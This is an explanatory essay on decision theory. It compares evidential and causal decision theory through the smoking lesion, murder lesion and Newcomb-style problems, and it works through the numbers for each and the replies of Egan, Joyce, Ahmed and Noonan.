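# The murder lesion problem and agents with hardwired dispositions

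## Evidence, causes and the smoking lesion problem

The murder lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the part of philosophy concerned with what a person should choose given her beliefs and desires. A would-be assassin has a tyrant in her sights and good reason to think that she would hit him. She also knows that most people who go through with such a shot have a hidden brain lesion that tends to make them miss. Should she shoot? Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005) introduced the case as an objection to causal decision theory (CDT), which ranks options by their expected effects. Many philosophers, including Egan, had adopted CDT because its rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), seemed to give the wrong answer in an older puzzle about smoking. That puzzle also involves a lesion but is simpler, so it is the better place to start.

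### Credence, utility and expected value

Decision theorists describe a person by her credences and utilities. Her credence in a claim is how strongly she believes it, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The utility of an outcome is how much she wants it. The unit is arbitrary, but writers on these puzzles usually use dollars, so an outcome with a utility of 1,000 is worth as much to her as $1,000. The expected value of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A coin flip that pays $20 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 10.

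The probabilities need some care. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing with fun at 5, passing without fun at 1, failing with fun at −2 and failing without fun at −8. She notices that not studying is better if she is going to pass (5 against 1) and also if she is going to fail (−2 against −8). Decision theorists say that not studying dominates studying, and the student concludes that she should not study.

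Her mistake is to treat passing as already fixed. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. The expected value of studying is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. The probability of each outcome therefore has to vary with the option she is considering, and EDT and CDT disagree about how it should vary.

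### Two formulas

One answer uses ordinary conditional probability. The probability of a state of the world *s* given an act *a*, written P(s | a), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of the act. It measures how strongly a person should believe in *s* once she learns that *a* has happened. EDT puts these probabilities into the average:

EDT value of a = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

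Here u(a, s) is the utility of doing *a* when the state is *s*, and Σ means a sum over all the states. Informally, EDT is the rule to choose the option that would be the best news.

The trouble is that one event can be evidence for another without doing anything to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads on the second toss becomes more likely, since the coin may well favour heads, but the first toss has no influence on the second. Followers of CDT want only the influence to count. Their rule is to choose the option with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the option does not cause:

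CDT value of a = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" operator to distinguish finding out that something has happened from making it happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, and the gas level (with the igniter) sets the flame. Someone who sees a high flame can infer that the knob is probably turned up. But if she produces the high flame herself by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match, the flame tells her nothing about the knob, because her action doesn't move it. In symbols, P(knob up | high flame) is greater than P(knob up), while P(knob up | do(high flame)) equals P(knob up).

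Some causal decision theorists formulate the theory differently. Hitchcock (2016) traces the interventionist version of CDT to a 1994 paper by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour. Earlier, Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, had the agent ask what would happen if she performed each act. David Lewis had her list the hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend on her acts, and weight each by her credence in it *before* she supposes any particular act. These versions can differ in unusual cases, but they recommend the same acts in the standard puzzles.

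EDT and CDT also agree about the student, provided that studying is correlated with passing only because it helps her pass. They can disagree only when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

### Common causes

The usual source of such evidence is a common cause, a factor that produces two things and so makes them correlated although neither causes the other. A causal graph can show this, using a point for each variable and an arrow from one point to another when the first variable directly influences the second. In the graph for the smoking lesion problem, one arrow runs from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer, but there is no arrow between smoking and cancer.

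The two kinds of supposition give different results on this graph. Learning that someone smokes makes the lesion more likely, by inference back along the left-hand arrow, and this makes cancer more likely, by inference forward along the right-hand arrow. To work out the effects of do(smoke), we first delete every arrow that points into smoking, because an intervention overrides whatever normally determines whether people smoke. No path then connects smoking to cancer, so the probability of cancer doesn't change.

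Medical researchers do something similar in a randomised trial. They flip a coin to decide who takes the drug, so education, insurance and all the other things that normally affect who takes it no longer do. If the patients on the drug then do better, the researchers can attribute the difference to the drug.

### The smoking lesion problem

In the 1950s it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than other people. Tobacco companies responded by suggesting that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the cancer. They were wrong, but their story has the structure just described, and philosophers have used versions of it ever since. The entry *Smoking Lesion* on the Alignment Forum, a research discussion site, describes the example as needlessly confusing because it contradicts the medical facts. The criticism is fair, because readers have to keep reminding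 themselves that cigarettes are harmless in this imaginary world.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit the problem to the philosopher Brian Skyrms and give a version with numbers. A lesion makes people love smoking. It also causes invariably fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it, while only 1% of everyone else gets the disease. Smoking has no effect on cancer. An agent who knows all this, but can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion, must decide whether to smoke. Smoking is worth 1,000 to her, whether or not she dies soon, and escaping death from cancer is worth 1,000,000.

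With the lesion, she has a 1% chance of avoiding cancer, which is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. Without it, she has a 99% chance, worth 990,000. Smoking adds 1,000 in either case.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 11,000 | 991,000 |
| Refrain | 10,000 | 990,000 |

The lesion therefore costs her 980,000, whatever she does. EDT weights the two columns by the probability of the lesion given each act:

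EDT value of smoking = 991,000 − 980,000 × P(lesion | smoke)

EDT value of refraining = 990,000 − 980,000 × P(lesion | refrain)

Under EDT, refraining has the higher expected utility if the gap between the two probabilities is larger than 1,000 ÷ 980,000, or about 0.00102, which is roughly a tenth of a percentage point. A tiny correlation is therefore enough: if 10.0% of those who refrain and 10.2% of smokers had the lesion, a follower of EDT who put these raw frequencies into her formula would give up smoking.

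A stronger correlation makes the case more vivid. Suppose that a fifth of the population smokes, and that 30% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 5% of non-smokers. Then 30.4% of smokers and 5.9% of non-smokers get cancer. EDT values smoking at 697,000 and refraining at 941,000, so the agent gives up a sure 1,000 for an apparent gain of 244,000. Yudkowsky and Soares use the most extreme correlation in their own model, where every smoker has the lesion and no non-smoker does. EDT then values smoking at 11,000 and refraining at 990,000.

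The CDT calculation is shorter. Because no arrow runs from smoking to the lesion, P(lesion | do(smoke)) and P(lesion | do(refrain)) are the same number. Call it *r*:

CDT value of smoking = 991,000 − 980,000 × r

CDT value of refraining = 990,000 − 980,000 × r

Smoking comes out exactly 1,000 ahead at every value of *r*. In the example population, one person in ten has the lesion, so *r* is 0.1, and smoking comes to 893,000 and not smoking to 892,000. If the agent were almost sure she had the lesion, both figures would be much lower, but the difference would still be 1,000.

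Suppose instead that smoking causes cancer, as it does in the real world, and that it accounts for the whole difference between the cancer rates of 30.4% and 5.9%. The CDT values change to 697,000 for smoking and 941,000 for refraining, so CDT now also favours refraining. The EDT values stay the same. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the general point that, on this way of calculating, it should make no difference to a follower of EDT whether smoking causes cancer or merely indicates a predisposition to it.

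### The case against EDT

Most people who write about the problem think that the agent should smoke, and that it counts against EDT if it implies otherwise. Egan, who calls the agent Susan, asks readers to set their theories aside and imagine being her. Egan expects them to say that they would smoke and would not think themselves irrational for it.

Refraining from smoking does not change Susan's chance of cancer. She gives up 1,000 only to avoid bad evidence about a condition that she either already has or does not have. That might make sense if she cared about *believing* herself healthy, but by stipulation she cares about being healthy. Lewis calls what EDT encourages here "an irrational policy of managing the news". Joyce (2009) describes the causal decision theorist's position as the view that when an act indicates an outcome it does not cause, the decision maker should ignore the act's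 purely evidential value.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an argument about a related puzzle that also applies well here. Suppose a doctor who wishes Susan well has seen a scan of her arteries. If the scan shows the lesion, the doctor will advise her to smoke, since 11,000 is more than 10,000. If the scan is clean, the doctor will give the same advice, since 991,000 is more than 990,000. Susan can work out this advice without consulting the doctor, so it is strange for a theory of rational choice to imply that she should not smoke.

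One attraction of EDT is that its formula needs only ordinary probabilities, whereas causation is such a troublesome notion that Bertrand Russell wanted the word removed from philosophy. Defenders can also dispute the numbers, most famously with the tickle defence, on which an agent who knows her own desires already has the evidence that her act would otherwise supply. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are critics of EDT, object to the problem itself. If everyone in the agent's population follows EDT, nobody smokes, so there is no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers drop it. Their objection seems right as far as it goes. The arithmetic above assumes that the frequencies in a mixed population are also the right credences for one reflective agent deciding what to do, and its result depends heavily on that assumption.

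### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a more famous problem related to the smoking lesion. The physicist William Newcomb invented it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so the agent should take one. Under CDT, the agent should take both, because her choice can't affect what is in the opaque box, just as smoking can't affect whether someone has the lesion, and taking both adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds.

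These are the same values that EDT gave in Yudkowsky and Soares's limiting version of the smoking lesion. They match because Yudkowsky and Soares follow Gibbard and Harper in treating the two problems as one for both EDT and CDT, with the lesion in place of the agent's predisposition and smoking in place of taking both boxes. Yet many people who think it obvious that Susan should smoke also think it obvious that they would take only the million and leave the $1,000 behind, and philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without settling it. CDT's defenders reply that the predictor rewards irrational people.

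Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should both smoke and one-box, and they support this with a test that even a follower of CDT should accept. Suppose she is offered a binding contract to take one box before the predictor makes its prediction. She signs, because the contract will affect the prediction. If she is instead offered a binding contract never to smoke, before any cancer has spread, she declines, because she would lose 1,000 and her chance of survival would not change. The predictor responds to how the agent will decide, while the lesion does not. Yudkowsky and Soares base their own proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), on this difference. FDT is the rule to choose whichever output of one's decision procedure would give the best results.

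## State the murder lesion case and compute the first verdicts

CDT handles the smoking lesion problem easily because smoking leaves Susan 1,000 better off whether or not she has the lesion, so she doesn't need to know how likely the lesion is. In the murder lesion problem, the lesion makes the act fail, so whether the act is worth doing depends on whether the agent has the lesion. A follower of CDT therefore has to assign a probability to having the lesion before she can choose.

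### Egan's case

Egan's agent, Mary, is deciding whether to shoot a man named Alfred. If she shoots and hits him, things will go very well for her. If she shoots and misses, things will go very badly, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts on his life and resents them. If she doesn't shoot, her life will go on as before, tolerable but not great.

Mary has been practising at the shooting range, her gun is accurate and well maintained, and Alfred is large and slow. So she thinks if she were to shoot, she would very probably hit him. But she also knows about a brain lesion that makes people more likely to attempt murder and spoils their aim when they fire. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most people who shoot miss.

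Egan gives a hit a utility of 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0, so shooting is worthwhile if Mary is more likely to hit than to miss. Her credence that she would hit if she shot is above 0.5. Her credence that she would hit *given that she does shoot* is below 0.5, since her shooting would be strong evidence that she has the lesion. Egan doesn't give exact credences, but suppose they are 0.7 and 0.3. CDT uses 0.7, Mary's credence before she supposes that she shoots, so the value of shooting is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4. EDT uses 0.3, so the value of shooting is −4.

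Mary's two credences are consistent because she isn't sure that she will shoot. If she is not going to, she probably lacks the lesion and would have hit, and this possibility raises her overall credence to 0.7. So she can't be too confident that she will shoot. Egan puts the limit at 0.5, which is slightly too strict, because the limit is exactly 0.5 only if Mary is certain that she will miss if she shoots. With a 30% credence that she will hit if she shoots, she could be up to about 71% confident of shooting and still think, overall, that she would be more likely to hit than to miss. Still, the case requires that Mary has not made up her mind.

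### Joyce's numbers

The philosopher James Joyce later gave the problem a more exact form. In the version in Joyce (2012), Alfred is a despot, and life in the agent's country would be better if she killed him. She has a gun aimed at his head and no moral qualms, so only the lesion should give her pause. One person in five has it. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Joyce also makes a miss three times as bad as a hit is good:

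| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Unlike smoking in Susan's case, shooting is worse in the left-hand column and better in the right-hand one, so neither option dominates the other.

The probabilities are easier to follow with whole people. Imagine 1,000 people in Mary's position:

| | Lesion | No lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 160 | 80 | 240 |
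| Refrain | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 who shoot, 160 have the lesion, so the probability of the lesion given shooting is 160 ÷ 240, or 2/3. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer without the imaginary crowd:

P(lesion | shoot) = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24 = 2/3

Refraining is evidence against having the lesion. Only 40 of the 760 people who refrain have it, or about 5%.

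### The two verdicts

EDT weights the outcomes of shooting by the probabilities given that Mary shoots:

EDT value of shooting = 2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10 ≈ −16.7

EDT value of refraining = 0

Under EDT, Mary should therefore refrain. The 1 in 19 figure doesn't affect this calculation, because refraining is worth 0 with or without the lesion.

For CDT, the causal graph matters. One arrow runs from the lesion to shooting and another from the lesion to Mary's aim. Shooting and aim then both have arrows to the outcome. This last part is new, since in the smoking lesion problem no arrow ran from smoking to cancer. To work out the effects of do(shoot), we delete the arrow from the lesion to shooting. The arrow from the lesion to her aim stays, and the probability of the lesion stays at 0.2:

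CDT value of shooting = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

CDT value of refraining = 0

Under CDT, Mary should shoot.

EDT's figure is the average for the 240 people, out of 1,000, who shoot of their own accord. They make 80 hits worth 800 in total and 160 misses worth −4,800, which averages −16.7 each. CDT's figure is the average that a randomised trial of shooting would produce. If all 1,000 were forced to shoot, there would be 800 hits and 200 misses, for an average of 2, assuming that the 720 people without the lesion who hold back would have hit if they had fired. CDT and EDT disagree about which figure should guide Mary, who would be shooting of her own accord but has not done so yet.

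### Where CDT's verdict changes

If *p* is the probability of the lesion, the value of shooting is

−30 × p + 10 × (1 − p) = 10 − 40p

EDT and CDT share this formula and differ only in what they put in for *p*. The formula's value falls to zero when *p* is 1/4.

| Probability of the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|
| 1/19 (given that she refrains) | 7.9 |
| 0.2 (before supposing either act) | 2 |
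| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −10 |
| 2/3 (given that she shoots) | −16.7 |

According to CDT, Mary should shoot if she thinks the probability that she has the lesion is below 0.25, and should not if she thinks it is above 0.25. Her probability of 0.2 is only five percentage points below that threshold. Joyce's defence of CDT relies on this. He thinks that Mary should not act on the figure of 0.2 until she has taken into account the evidence about the lesion that her leaning towards shooting provides.

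At Joyce's rates of shooting, the two theories also disagree only when between 4% and 25% of people have the lesion. Below 4%, fewer than a quarter of even those who shoot have it, so both theories favour shooting. Above 25%, both favour refraining. An objection to CDT that uses these rates therefore needs a lesion frequency in that range.

### Why Egan thinks that Mary should not shoot

Egan asks readers to put themselves in Mary's place, as he did with Susan, and he thinks that shooting is irrational. He supports this with the principle that, when a person has two options, it is irrational to choose the one she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. He allows exceptions when the stakes are lopsided, since a small chance of something wonderful can justify an act that will probably turn out badly, but Mary's stakes are not lopsided. CDT favours shooting, and the correct theory of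 rational choice would not favour an irrational act, so Egan concludes that CDT is not the correct theory.

He adds some cases in which failure is closer to certain. Suppose a woman has a time machine and is convinced that there is a single timeline that nobody can change. She wants to save a document thought to have burned in the library of Alexandria. She could sneak it out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. She has plenty of allies, equipment and time to plan, so while she is undecided, she may well think that she would succeed if she tried to prevent the fire. But the fire did happen, so if she does try, she will fail, and it would be silly to try.

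Similarly, suppose an infallible oracle tells a man that a rabid dog is going to bite him. Egan thinks that he should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. Poisoning the neighbours' dogs would be pointless. Neither case depends on complete certainty. The more the man trusts the oracle, the less sense it makes to try to avoid the bite.

On Egan's diagnosis, CDT is supposed to formalize the slogan "do what you expect will bring about the best results". It does this by holding fixed the agent's initial beliefs about what her acts would cause. The formula usually agrees with the slogan, but not when doing an act would itself be evidence about what the act causes. Holding the initial beliefs fixed makes CDT ignore the evidence in Susan's case, where ignoring it seems right, but also in Mary's case.

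A defender of CDT can question how the general principle applies to Mary. Before she decides, Mary does not expect that shooting *would* turn out worse than refraining, and in Joyce's version she is 80% confident that she would hit. She does expect that *if she does shoot*, she will miss. So she violates the principle only if "confidently expects" means what she would expect on learning that she had shot, which is close to what the two sides disagree about. The time travel and oracle cases help Egan here, because the agent knows that the attempt will fail, and it is then hard to see any merit in acting on the "would". Joyce's Mary is less extreme, since a person who shoots still has a one in three chance of hitting.

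This may partly explain why people's reactions differ. Egan reports that some people don't find shooting clearly irrational, but he says nearly everyone shares his verdict on a companion case, the Psychopath Button, in which Paul can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button that he thinks only a psychopath would press. Egan needs only one of the cases to succeed.

### The recipe

Mary's case is one of a family. Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, credits Egan with a recipe for turning Newcomb problems into counterexamples to CDT. As the forum post *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* explains, the recipe takes a counterexample to EDT, in which a common cause produces both an act and something bad, and changes the common cause so that it produces the act and also makes *the act* cause something bad.

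In Susan's case, the recipe gives a gene that makes people smoke and makes smokers vulnerable to cancer. Someone with the gene who never smokes is safe. If Susan smokes, she probably has the gene, in which case smoking may kill her. EDT then advises against smoking, which now seems sensible. CDT doesn't treat her smoking as evidence that she has the gene, so it can still favour smoking.

CDT favours smoking only if the gene is rare, as the post acknowledges. In the original problem, smoking is worth 1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000. Suppose the same utilities apply here, and that every smoker with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does. Then the CDT value of smoking, compared with refraining, is 1,000 minus 1,000,000 times the frequency of the gene, which is positive only if fewer than one person in 1,000 has it.

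This makes smoking an awkward example. If one person in 2,000 has the gene, Susan can be right that half of all smokers have it only if at most one person in 1,000 smokes. Assassination attempts are a better example because they are rare enough that a rare condition could cause most of them.

A commenter on the post suggests that epidemiologists already have a quantity suited to these cases. Besides a treatment's average effect on everybody, they estimate the "effect of treatment on the treated", which is the average difference that the treatment made to the people who actually took it. For shooting, this is

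E[value if she shoots | she shoots] − E[value if she refrains | she shoots]

where E stands for the average. With Joyce's numbers this comes to −16.7 − 0 = −16.7, whereas the average effect on everybody is 2. For smoking in the original smoking lesion problem, it comes to 1,000, because the smokers would have had exactly the same lesions if they hadn't smoked. So someone who went by this quantity would smoke and would not shoot, which are the two verdicts that Egan wants. The commenter concludes that CDT goes wrong by leaving information unused, and that EDT gets such cases right only because the numbers happen to be kind to it.

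I think the suggestion identifies the right piece of information, but Mary can't simply adopt it as a rule. She is not yet one of the people who shoot. For the 760 people who refrain, shooting would have been worth 7.9 on average, which favours shooting. Mary would have to know which group she belongs to, which depends on what she is about to decide.

### Is wanting to shoot already evidence?

The most common reply in online discussions is that Egan has misapplied CDT. Shooting is right if Mary lacks the lesion and wrong if she has it, and her choice can't add or remove a lesion, so CDT's advice depends on how likely she is to have one. But if she is pointing a gun at somebody and wants to fire, she already has some reason to suspect that she has a lesion that causes murder attempts. If she takes this into account first, CDT may well advise her to put the gun down. A commenter on *Smoking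 lesion as a counterexample to CDT* makes the equivalent point about smoking and proposes adding the agent's urges to the causal graph as a separate variable that the gene influences.

With Joyce's numbers, very little evidence would change CDT's verdict. The probability of having the lesion is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and the threshold is 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. A desire to shoot would be enough evidence to reach the threshold if it were just a third more common among people with the lesion than among people without it. Shooting itself is eight times as common among people with the lesion.

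The reply is right that CDT does not require Mary to ignore what she knows about herself. CDT holds the probability of the lesion fixed across the two options, but Mary can still base that probability on all her evidence, including her own desires. If the 0.2 in Joyce's version were just the frequency of the lesion in the general population, Mary would be wrong to use it.

But the 0.2 can also be the frequency among people who want to kill a despot and have him in their sights. In that case Mary has already taken her desire into account, and CDT still favours shooting. To avoid this result, the objector has to claim that no such case is possible, because once Mary has considered her desires, the act itself never provides enough further evidence to make a difference. That claim is much stronger than saying that murderous desires are evidence of the lesion.

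Another participant in the same thread points out that the patch would also protect EDT from Susan's case. If the lesion influences smoking only by making people want to smoke, and Susan knows that she wants to, then her smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, and under EDT she should smoke. A causal decision theorist who explains away Mary's case this way should therefore stop using Susan's case against EDT.

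### From Newcomb's problem to Mary

In *Smokers and psychos*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed (2010) replies to Egan without disputing the description of the cases. He argues that if the familiar Newcomb-type cases don't refute CDT, Egan's don't either, and that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever arguments against CDT already exist.

The reason for this isn't obvious, because taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem gains $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds, and Mary has no such guarantee. Harold Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, gives an argument that connects the two cases despite this difference. He takes its form from Ahmed's later paper *Push the Button* (2012) and some of its details from another of Egan's cases, Newcomb's Firebomb.

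An opaque box contains $1,000,000 and a firebomb. One transparent box contains $900, and another contains $1,000. The transparent boxes may contain hidden triggers, and if they do, opening either of them will set off the bomb and burn the million.

| | No triggers | Triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Opaque box and $900 box | $1,000,900 | $900 |
| Opaque box and $1,000 box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

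Noonan then considers four choices:

1. **The opaque box alone, or with the $900 box.** Nobody has predicted anything. The agent thinks that there is less than one chance in 200 million of a trigger, and that her choice has no connection with whether there is one. Adding the $900 box costs her less than half a cent in expected losses from the bomb, so everyone agrees that she should add it.
2. **The opaque box with the $900 box, or with the $1,000 box.** A nearly infallible predictor has installed triggers in both transparent boxes if he expected her to choose the $1,000 box, and has done nothing if he expected her to choose the $900 box. The $1,000 box leaves her exactly $100 better off in either case, but choosing it is strong evidence that the million will burn. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem. EDT favours the $900 box, and anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should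 favour the $1,000 box.
3. **All three options.** The predictor again installs triggers only if he expects her to choose the $1,000 box. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should still prefer the $1,000 box to the $900 box, and should still prefer the $900 box to the opaque box alone. The $1,000 box is then the only option left that she can rationally choose.
4. **The opaque box alone, or with the $1,000 box.** The $900 box is no longer available. Taking away an inferior option can't make a good option bad, so she should still open the $1,000 box.

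The last choice is Newcomb's Firebomb. The agent can have a million dollars for certain, and she is nearly sure that opening the $1,000 box will burn the million. Egan thinks opening the $1,000 box is irrational. But someone who follows the argument from the beginning and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem seems committed to opening it.

Noonan says the same reasoning covers the murder lesion problem, and this is easy to check with Joyce's numbers. Suppose Mary can hire a second rifle for a fee of 1. She would shoot as accurately with it as with her own gun, but the lesion does not make people more likely to choose it. Firing the hired rifle is worth 9 if she lacks the lesion and −31 if she has it.

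If Mary can choose only between the hired rifle and refraining, the rifle is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−31) = 1 and refraining is worth 0, so both theories favour firing. If she can choose only between the two guns, her own is better by 1 whether or not she has the lesion. This is the smoking lesion problem with a smaller prize, and anyone who thinks Susan should smoke ought to think Mary should use her own gun. When all three options are available and the probability of the lesion is 0.2, CDT values her own gun at 2, the hired rifle at 1 and refraining at 0. Without the hired rifle, this is the original murder lesion problem, and CDT still favours shooting.

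The argument's weak point is the choice among all three options. Mary prefers the hired rifle to refraining only while she thinks the probability that she has the lesion is below 0.225. That was a safe assumption when the hired rifle was the only gun. Once her own gun is available, she may start to expect to use it, and then she should become more confident that she has the lesion. If the probability reaches 2/3, the hired rifle is worth −17.7 and refraining is much better. So with all three options available, she may no longer prefer the hired rifle to refraining.

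Noonan discusses the corresponding point about the boxes in a footnote, where he accepts that an agent convinced she will open the $1,000 box must think she would do better with the opaque box alone than with the $900 box. But he says she still has the original argument for preferring the $900 box, because nothing in the choice between *those two* options bears on whether there are triggers. This reply seems to me to overlook that CDT ranks options by the agent's credences at the time, and hers have changed. The argument from Newcomb's problem is convincing against a causal decision theorist who calculates the values once, from her initial credences, and then acts, but it is less convincing against one who recalculates them as her credences change.

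Noonan notes another way out, which is to say that every option in the three-way choice is irrational because some other option is better. Few people will want to say this when one of the options is a guaranteed million dollars.

### The same argument in reverse

Anyone who accepts the link between the cases can argue from it in either direction. Noonan reads Ahmed as arguing that the acts Egan rejects are rational. Noonan argues instead that if taking both boxes is rational in Newcomb's problem, then opening the $1,000 box is rational in Newcomb's Firebomb. Since opening that box is not rational, he concludes that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is not rational either.

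Noonan argues that it is irrational to open the $1,000 box in Newcomb's Firebomb by asking what an agent could say in favour of doing so. In Newcomb's problem, a person who takes both boxes knows beforehand that she will get more than she would by taking one, whatever the predictor has done. Even if she ends up with only $1,000, she can say afterwards that she would have had nothing if she had taken one box. A person who opens the $1,000 box in Newcomb's Firebomb has to admit afterwards that she would have been far richer if she had left it alone. Noonan thinks that the only reason anyone has for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is the guarantee of doing better than the alternative, and opening the $1,000 box in Newcomb's Firebomb carries no such guarantee.

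Noonan considers an agent who is confident that she will take only the opaque box, and therefore thinks there are no triggers. He denies that she could aim for the full $1,001,000, because she is virtually certain that she won't end up with that amount whatever she does, and she would be giving up a certain million for a tiny chance of slightly more. This is quite persuasive as a description of how the choice would feel. A causal decision theorist will object that the chance is tiny only because the agent is so unlikely to open the box. If she is right that there are no triggers, opening it *would* get her the money.

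Noonan's defence of Egan's verdict also gives his opponents an argument. If a guarantee is the only reason for taking both boxes, and Newcomb's Firebomb has no guarantee, it seems a person could reasonably take both boxes in one case and leave the $1,000 box alone in the other. The series of four choices is supposed to rule this out, so anyone who wants to combine the two verdicts has to say which step fails, not just point out that the first and last cases differ.

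Noonan tentatively suggests a deeper reason why taking both boxes is a mistake. He imagines a businessman whose only wish is to do better in any deal than his rival *would* have done in his place. The businessman could make $900,000 easily, $2 million with honest effort or $3 million by cheating, and he thinks his rival would have made at most $1 million. His concrete goal is therefore to make more than $1 million. This rules out the easy $900,000 but gives him no reason to choose between $2 million and $3 million.

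A person who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has a similar wish, to get more than she would have got by taking one. Once she has decided to take both, she thinks that the opaque box is empty, so the wish gives her the concrete goal of getting more than $0. But she still believes that if she takes one box she will get more than $0, so the goal gives her no reason to prefer taking both. Noonan says that his main conclusion doesn't depend on this explanation. That matters because causal decision theorists have no reason to accept it. They think that comparisons with what would have happened matter in their own right, not only when they produce a concrete goal.

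### What each side has to give up

The dispute comes down to three claims that can't all be true:

- It is rational for Susan to smoke and for an agent in Newcomb's problem to take both boxes.
- If that is so, it is rational for Mary to shoot.
- It is irrational for Mary to shoot.

Egan accepts the claims about Susan and Mary, so he has to deny the link between them. He also needs a theory that explains why evidence from the act should count in one case and not in the other, and he says he wishes he had one. *Egan and Agents* tries to provide one by revising EDT. It proposes a test for cases in which the usual conditional credences would mislead the agent, who then replaces them with fictional ones that are the same for every option. For Susan, this means giving the lesion the same probability whether or not she smokes, so smoking scores 1,000 higher than not smoking. The test has to pick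 out Susan's case but not Mary's, which is difficult.

A defender of CDT who accepts Ahmed's conditional and thinks it is rational to take both boxes has to say that it is rational for Mary to shoot. Yet the people who shoot get −16.7 on average, when they could have had 0. The defender can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that this average reflects who tends to shoot, not what shooting does. That reply is less comforting here, since two-thirds of the people who shoot are worse off *because they shot*, whereas in Newcomb's problem each person who takes both boxes is $1,000 richer than she would otherwise have been.

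Noonan gives up the claim about Newcomb's problem and extends his conclusion to Newcomb-style cases in general. If that includes the smoking lesion, Susan has to give up a harmless pleasure for nothing. People who would take one box but still smoke, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, can't avoid the problem by rejecting only the part about predictors, because the version with the hired rifle has no predictor. That version relies on the judgement that a person should take a small benefit that is available with or without the lesion, which is what they judge about Susan.

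Some causal decision theorists reject the link for a different reason. They think CDT doesn't recommend that Mary shoot. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that under CDT a rational agent could not settle on pressing the psychopath button, because once she had decided to press it, not pressing would look much better. Nor, he argues, could she settle on leaving it alone. This seems to me the most promising reply on behalf of CDT, because it explains why the ranking in the three-way choice can change without requiring anyone to defend shooting. The drawback is that CDT no longer yields the simple recommendation that the figure of +2 seemed to provide.

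## Check whether the act still tells the agent anything

Shooting has a value of −16.7 under EDT because two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion. But Mary needs the probability that she herself has the lesion, given everything she knows, and she may already know enough about herself that her act would tell her nothing more about whether she has it. In that case she should not use two-thirds when she applies EDT, or 0.2 when she applies CDT, and the two theories may recommend the same act.

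### Frequencies and credences

A predictor's accurate record can mislead an agent who knows how the predictions were made. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) discusses a game-show version of Newcomb's problem by Viger, Hefer and Viger. The predictor, Cassandra, is right about 99% of contestants. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only whether she was one. The student knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. For her, the probability that the box is full if she takes it alone is close to zero, despite Cassandra's overall accuracy, so under EDT she should take both boxes.

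Neal distinguishes between the probabilities an outside observer would take from past records and those the participant herself should hold. He counts a case as a genuine Newcomb problem only if nothing the participant knows makes the record a poor guide for her. Her knowledge includes private facts, such as how much she hated her decision theory course or which way she is currently leaning. Ellery Eells made a similar distinction in 1981 between beliefs about a randomly selected person and beliefs about the person who is deciding.

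Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, builds a distinction of this kind into the formulas. He defines EDT and CDT so that their followers maximise an average for the population they belong to. His alternative, personal decision theory, tells each agent to choose the act from which she estimates that *she* would get the most. He compares theories by the average utility that would result if a policymaker made everyone follow them. By this measure, no theory does better than personal decision theory if the agents' estimates are correct and a theory affects their utility only through their acts.

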